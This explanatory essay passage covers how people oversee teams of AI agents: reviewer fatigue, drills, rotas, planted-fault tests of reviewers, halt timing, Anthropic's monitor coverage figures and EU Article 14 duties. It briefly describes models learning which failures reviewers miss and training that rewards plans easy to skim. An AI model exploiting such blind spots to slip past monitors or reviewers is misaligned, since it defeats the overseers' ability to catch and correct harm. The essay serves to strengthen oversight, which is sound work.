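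Mitchell and colleagues also worry that this could affect how agents are trained. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads well, and training on her approvals would favour confident plans that are easy to skim. Those plans would make her next review even more superficial. The paper describes this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

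Their evidence for lost ability is uneven. They cite early brain recordings that found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but brain activity during one task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. They also cite developers' complaints that supervising agents is dull, though people don't necessarily get worse at dull work. Much of the cited research is about using AI in general, whereas an overseer who spends her days looking for agents' mistakes might get better at finding them, at least if she learns which ones she missed.

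Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. One is that the effects are modest and users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. This is a good reason to expect slow adaptation, but it doesn't rule it out. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise it, though we don't know whether they supervise it better.

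Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. They recommend several such tools, but argue that an explanation helps only if the reader can still judge it, and that a better display can't make her less tired or more expert. The display experiments partly support this argument, since extra information often helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

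The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, or making AI do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. Those requirements oblige firms to have overseers, but they aren't evidence that overseers prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue more convincingly that some alignment training depends on people's ratings, so the training may get worse if those people become worse judges.

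A firm has reason to take precautions even if overseeing agents damages nobody's judgement. The engineer gets less practice at writing payment code than she used to, and she may have to write some in an emergency.

### Doing some of the work by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators apparently wanted to do this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

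Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this in 1996, in a flight simulation like the one in the earlier gauge experiments. People worked for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been doing badly took over. The remaining participants left the gauges to the automation throughout.

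All the groups noticed few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had done it noticed significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. That is a large benefit from ten minutes of work, but the experiment ended less than an hour later, so we don't know how long it lasts. The experiment also didn't measure whether people could repair the failures they noticed.

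Letting people keep a small part of the job may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), 12 professional pilots monitored instruments and tracked a course while a computer helped them find and fire at targets. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they did the final step of the targeting themselves than when the computer did all of it. This is only weak evidence because the study had so few pilots.

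The engineer couldn't keep up if she took over the work of a dozen agents for ten minutes, but she could take one task a week from the shared list and finish it without AI. The best tasks would make her use the original sources. For example, to send a single refund through the provider's test service by hand, she would have to look up the currency unit.

### Drills

Drivers in the takeover studies were faster if they had already experienced a takeover, which suggests that rehearsal helps. But the earlier takeover was usually in the same experiment, so they may have been expecting another. The studies therefore don't show that a drill would still help the engineer three months later.

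Bainbridge recommended simulators but warned that no trainer can simulate an unknown fault. Training should therefore teach general strategies, and trainers can simulate events that the trainees don't know about. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the problem.

For a drill, a colleague could put a fault into a sealed copy of the shop with a dummy payment service. The engineer would have to stop the agents, list everything that depends on the fault and pay a few refunds by hand while the colleague timed each stage. The engineer's deadline of 10:44 pm for noticing the note about cents assumed she could understand the problem in ten minutes. If the drill showed that she needed 50 minutes, the deadline would move to 10:04 pm, and the shop would need an earlier alert or a longer delay before payouts.

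### Shifts, rotation and separate reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. The evidence for shorter shifts comes mainly from the vigilance experiments, in which people began to miss more signals within about half an hour. Nobody appears to have tested how long shifts should be for people who oversee agents.

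Very short shifts would have their own cost, because the next person needs time to catch up. If each handover takes 15 minutes and the agents run for 12 hours a day, these are the costs:

| Length of each turn | Turns a day | Extra staff time for handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3 hours |
| 2 hours | 6 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3 | 45 minutes |

Information can also get lost at each handover. Two-hour turns seem a reasonable compromise for someone who is reviewing work and asking questions rather than just waiting for a signal, but this is a guess for the shop to test.

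Rotation can give people both rest and practice if they spend the time between turns on unaided work. The 1996 experiment gives this idea some indirect support. Moving people to unrelated jobs would also rest them, but they would forget more about the payment project.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep the overseer separate from anyone who benefits when the agents' work is approved. They take this from Sterz and colleagues, who include good intentions among their conditions for oversight. The argument is based on incentives, not experiments with agent teams. The separation still works when everybody is tired, but a separate reviewer knows less about the project, so this suits a few important releases better than minute-by-minute supervision.

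### A rota for one team

Suppose the shop's agents work from 8 am to 8 pm, five days a week. The engineer shares the oversight with Ben and another colleague, Carla. Each of them watches for two hours, does other work for about four and then watches again:

| | Arrives | First turn | Second turn | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 7:45 am | 8–10 am | 2–4 pm | 4 pm |
| Ben | 9:45 am | 10 am–noon | 4–6 pm | 6 pm |
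| Carla | 11:45 am | noon–2 pm | 6–8 pm | 8 pm |

Each person starts 15 minutes before a turn to read the note and question whoever is finishing. At 7:45 am nobody is there to question, so the engineer just reads Carla's note from the night before. During a handover, the software holds any irreversible action. Between turns, people have lunch and do their own work, including two hours a week on a payment task without AI. Each week, one of the three does a 90-minute drill that another has prepared, so each person does one every three weeks.

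A finance manager who gets no bonus for finishing the migration approves the releases, large refunds and customer emails. These approvals took 77 minutes a day in the earlier estimate. She needs to know the provider's rules and have the power to refuse approval.

The whole arrangement takes about 83 hours of staff time a week:

| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Watching the agents | 60 |
| Handovers | 7.5 |
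| Payment tasks without AI | 6 |
| One drill, for two people | 3 |
| Separate approval | 6.4 |

That is about two full-time jobs, and 38% more than the watching alone would take. If the shop can't afford it, running the agents for fewer hours would be safer than dropping the handovers and practice. The shop should also train a fourth person, so that one person's illness doesn't double someone else's watching.

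The agents stop at 8 pm because nobody watches them after that, but the refund code they wrote keeps issuing refunds. One of the three people on the team is on call. If an alert wakes her at 11 pm, she can't work out what the agents did all day before more money leaves, and she shouldn't be expected to. She checks that the automatic limit has frozen payouts, freezes them herself if it hasn't, and leaves the diagnosis for the morning, when a colleague can check her reasoning.

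## Testing whether the oversight works

The shop now has limits, approvals, a display and a rota, but many of the numbers used to set them are guesses. If nobody finds a wrong refund for a month, the agents may have made no serious mistakes, or they may have made some that nobody noticed. To tell the difference, the shop needs to test its oversight with faults it already knows about.

### Planted faults

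A planted fault is an error that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. While a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a prerecorded picture of a bomb or another threat. This is called threat image projection, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that many airports use it to measure how well their screeners detect threats. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get, because real bombs are so rare.

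At the shop, a colleague who doesn't review the agents' work could change one amount in finished refund code, or add a line to a summary reporting a test nobody ran. He would record each fault in a list the reviewers can't see. If a reviewer approved the faulty work, the software would stop the work from going live and tell her what she had missed.

A projected image of a bomb can't hurt anyone, but agents may build on a false note planted in their shared files, and the test would then cause the damage it was supposed to measure. It is safer to plant faults in finished work just before someone reviews it. The shop needs a copy of the whole project, sealed off from the real one, to test whether the engineer would notice an error while it spreads.

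Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the test. A screener could learn to recognise the edited picture instead of the bomb. An engineer could likewise learn that a note with no author in the log is always a test. The shop could avoid this by reusing mistakes its agents have made, much as Evans and colleagues used old breast scans.

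The score depends on which faults are planted. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find, and accounting for the difficulty of each image. In the silent-defect experiment, people fixed 75% of the billing defects but 8% of those in class times. At those rates, a test with 20 faults of each kind would give a score of about 42%, and one with 30 billing faults and 10 class-time faults would give about 58%. A firm should therefore report the score for each kind of fault separately, because otherwise it could raise its overall score by planting easier faults.

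Even airports can't assume their results are accurate. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis on screeners' work, cautions that researchers have barely studied whether projection data are reliable and valid.

### What 30 catches out of 40 can show

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75%. With only 40 faults, luck could have changed that rate a lot. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%, which is roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result, so the shop can't tell from this test whether its reviewers miss one fault in seven or two in five.

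To show that reviewers rarely miss anything, the shop would need a longer test. If they catch every fault, it can use this formula:

chance of catching every fault = (1 − miss rate)^(number planted)

Reviewers who miss 5% of faults have a 5.1% chance of catching 58 in a row and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. So if they catch all 59, the shop can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. The test has to be longer if the shop allows a miss:

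| To show a miss rate below | Faults needed if reviewers catch all | Faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good reviewer can easily fail this test. Someone who misses only 2% of faults has about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so she usually couldn't show that she misses fewer than 5%. The shop shouldn't repeat the test until she passes, because a reviewer who really does miss 5% would have an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

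Small tests are also unreliable for comparing people or conditions. The shop guessed that two hours was a sensible length for an overseer's turn, and it could check this by comparing how many faults she catches in each hour. Even a drop from 17 of 20 in the first hour to 13 of 20 in the second could easily be chance, so the shop would have to combine results from many turns before changing the rota.

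### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 59 faults, so the shop must also count how often reviewers object to sound work. It needs carefully checked items for this count, because an apparent false alarm may be a real fault that nobody knew about.

Suppose Carla catches 36 of 40 planted faults but also objects to 60 of 200 sound items, while the engineer catches 30 faults and objects to 4 sound items. Carla catches more faults, but the engineer is better at telling faulty work from sound work, as measured by d′, the measure of sensitivity used in vigilance research (2.7 against Carla's 1.8).

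The engineer may want too much evidence before she objects. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, she could catch 90% of the faults, as Carla does, by objecting to about 7% of sound items. The shop could encourage this by making clear that nobody will blame her for a reasonable false alarm. Carla probably needs more help with the subject, because asking her to object less often would make her miss more faults.

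### When faults are too common in the test

Planting faults to test the reviewers could make them look better than they are, because people find more targets when targets are common, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. Suppose the agents hand back 1,000 pieces of work a month, of which two have a serious fault. If the shop planted 59 more faults in one month, the share of faulty work would rise from 0.2% to about 6%.

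Planting five faults a month would keep the share below 1%, but the shop would need a year to reach 59. By then, it might have new agents and reviewers, and the results from the first months would be weak evidence about the current team.

Airports partly avoid this problem by projecting threats all the time, which makes them an ordinary part of the screener's work and helps counter the tendency to miss rare ones. The shop could do the same by planting a few faults every week indefinitely. It would then be measuring its catch rate under the conditions its reviewers really work in. If it stopped planting faults, it could no longer rely on the old figure.

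### Freezing the screen

Planted faults don't show how well a reviewer understood the rest of the work. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure how well pilots in aircraft simulators understand their situation. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what is happening, then checks the answers against the simulator's records.

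The shop could blank the engineer's screen for a few minutes and ask her questions at each of Endsley's three levels:

- Which helpers have changed the refund files in the past 15 minutes?
- Which shared facts have no source, and which files rely on them?
- What is the next action that nobody can undo, and when will it happen?

Her answers could help locate a problem. If she gets the first question right but not the second, she is probably reading the display without seeing how the parts fit together. Asking her how well she understands the work can't replace these questions, because people in the silent-defect experiment were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed.

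Critics object that freeze probes test memory. An engineer doesn't need to remember which helper changed a file if she can look it up in two seconds. Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative for air traffic controllers, in which the experimenter asks questions with the display on and times the answers. This probably suits an agent team better, because much of the overseer's job is finding things in a record. The shop could use both methods, blanking the screen only for questions about facts the overseer would need in an emergency, such as the time of the next payout.

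During a freeze in the live shop, nobody is watching the agents, so the software should hold irreversible actions as it does at a handover. A good score doesn't prove that the engineer would act on what she knows, or that her controls would work.

### Timing a halt

A halt drill tests whether people can stop the agents before a fault does serious harm. The clock should run from when the fault appears until its effects end. Starting the clock when someone presses the stop button would leave out most of the delay, as figures such as OpenAI's 35 seconds do.

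Here is how one drill might go in a sealed copy of the shop:

| Minutes after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Faulty refund code starts running |
| 4 | The software raises an alert |
| 11 | The engineer opens it |
| 19 | She decides to stop the team |
| 20 | She gives the order |
| 21 | The last agent stops |
| 27 | The last wrong refund goes out |

The halt command stopped the agents within a minute, but the wrong refunds continued for another six minutes because the payment program kept running. The shop might never have discovered this by testing only the halt command. After each drill, someone should also check that the system reached its safe state, with payouts on hold and no customer records left half converted.

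Some drills should be unannounced, and some should happen at night or when the first person on call doesn't answer. At least one should start with the main halt system broken, as happened when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

The average time can be misleading. If nine drills take 12 minutes and a tenth takes 55, the average is about 16 minutes, which is within a 20-minute intervention window even though the shop was too late in one of the ten drills. Ten successes in a row would show only that the failure rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence.

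The shop can combine the results of the two kinds of test. If reviewers catch 75% of faults and stop the harm in time in 90% of those cases, the shop prevents harm from about two-thirds of faults. Faster halts can't raise that share above 75%, so the shop would gain more from better reviews.

### Signs in everyday reviews

Drills and planted faults cover only a small part of the work, while the software records every review. Mitchell and colleagues list several patterns in these records that may mean a reviewer's attention is fading:

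- Her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or they take no longer when the work gets more complex.
- She disagrees with the agents less often as time goes on or as the work gets harder.
- She stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Suppose the engineer spends four minutes on a change of 100 lines and five minutes on one of 1,000 lines. At ten words a line, the longer change would take 40 minutes just to read, so she can't have read it all. But she may have run a good test that made most of the reading unnecessary. The pattern is a reason to look more closely, for example by having a colleague review ten of her past approvals from scratch, but it doesn't prove that she did anything wrong.

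Mitchell and colleagues favour planted faults because missing one is direct evidence of weaker judgement. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. But they raise two objections to measuring reviewers at all.

One objection to testing reviewers is that it is a form of workplace surveillance, since a manager could use the data to judge someone's performance. This matters for the quality of the evidence as well as for fairness, because reviewers who expect punishment for a miss have a reason to hide their mistakes or reject anything doubtful. The shop could tell everyone that tests take place, keep individual results away from the people who decide pay, and show managers only the team's figures. That would make it harder to deal with a reviewer who misses far more than the others, so somebody she trusts, such as a trainer, would need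 to see her results.

The other objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. If the shop rewarded long reviews, the engineer could leave a window open while she answered email. If it rewarded her for finding planted faults, she might spend her time looking for signs that a fault was planted. Changing the faults regularly and comparing several measures would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it entirely. Mitchell and colleagues say more work is needed on how best to handle these trade-offs.

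They also warn that models could learn which failures people are likely to notice. The register of planted faults would be a good guide to this, because it lists what the reviewers missed. The shop should keep the register where the agents can't read it and make sure nobody trains them on it.

### Coverage at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how well it oversees agents inside the company. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also explained its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

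A Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the figures for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. Anthropic also measures review latency, the delay before a review.

If each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute, day and night, they would take about 302 million actions a week, and the monitors would block about 6,000. If the 50 human reviews came from the same agents, people would look at one case for every six million actions. Software therefore does nearly all of the checking, and people depend on it to select the cases they review.

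That may be a sensible arrangement, but the 100% describes coverage, the share of actions checked. Effectiveness also depends on how often the check recognises a harmful action and whether the response comes in time. A firm that checks every action and recognises 40% of the harmful ones would catch fewer than a firm that checks 60% of actions and recognises 90% of the harmful ones among those (40% against 54%).

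The low blocking rate is also inconclusive, because it could mean that the agents almost never do anything harmful or that the monitors rarely recognise it when they do. Human reviewers can't tell which is true if they see only the cases the monitors picked out. According to 박정환's summary, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and independent testers would have to try to get past them. Such testing follows the same idea as planting faults for a human reviewer.

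A coverage figure also depends on a complete list of the places where agents or models operate. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap of this kind. Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Those classifiers are separate from the monitors that watch its internal agents, so the gap doesn't contradict the 100% figure. But it gives outsiders good reason to ask how a firm knows its list is complete.

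Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these. If they can also run their own tests, they could provide evidence of how well the oversight works, which coverage alone can't show.

### What the EU AI Act requires

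Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and judging whether someone should get a loan. The rules probably don't cover the shop's payment project, but they would probably apply to a team of agents that chose whom to interview.

The article says what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A firm could test each of these abilities:

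| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect problems | Planted faults |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice | Bad recommendations mixed with good ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions during a freeze |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A drill in which she undoes an action |
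| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Timed halt drills |

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no time limit for stopping a system. A firm could provide a clear manual, a trained reviewer and a working stop button without knowing whether the reviewer would press it in time.

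These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's note on the original proposal, lists human oversight among the duties with new dates. Under the final amendments, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, firms with Annex III systems have about a year to find out whether their overseers can do what the article describes.

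### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and argued that such policies can make things worse.

Green worried mainly that a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person overseeing it. The oversight policy makes the algorithm seem safe enough to use, although that person can't correct its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the overseer instead of on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

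Companies can use human oversight in the same way. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from the software company Unless, complains that almost every AI governance document promises to keep a human in the loop, and that this promise takes no effort to write. It argues that in practice the promise usually means somebody clicks "yes". Anthropic's paid testers would have satisfied many such promises, even though they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

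One reply is that Green's argument applies to nominal oversight, where a firm names an overseer and assumes she can do the job. A firm that has measured how many faults she catches and how quickly she can stop the agents has evidence that outsiders can examine. Green himself wanted government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the case before an agency could go ahead.

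This reply is convincing only if a poor score leads to changes, such as fewer agents, a longer delay before payouts or a ban on some actions. If the shop's reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted faults and the shop just filed the result, the test would give the agents the same undeserved respectability that Green objected to. Tests also can't show whether an organisation should use a system in the first place. If a team of agents is instructed to reject job applicants for an unfair reason, an overseer might catch every technical error and the rejections would still be unfair.

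### What an outside assessor should ask for

An assessor from the shop's bank or insurer can't watch the team for a year. She can learn a good deal in a few days from the following evidence:

- The results of every planted-fault test, including failed and abandoned ones, with separate figures for each kind of fault.
- The number of false alarms on work that someone has independently checked.
- How common faults were in the tests compared with ordinary work.
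- The full timing of each halt drill, especially the slowest, with bank records showing when the payments stopped.
- A list of every route by which the agents can act, and the check that covers each one.
- How often the automatic monitors detect known misbehaviour, preferably as measured by someone outside the firm.
- Review times for simple and complex work at the team's normal load.
- An example of something the firm changed because a test went badly.

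She should also plant a few faults of her own, since the firm's reviewers may have got used to the ones their colleagues choose.
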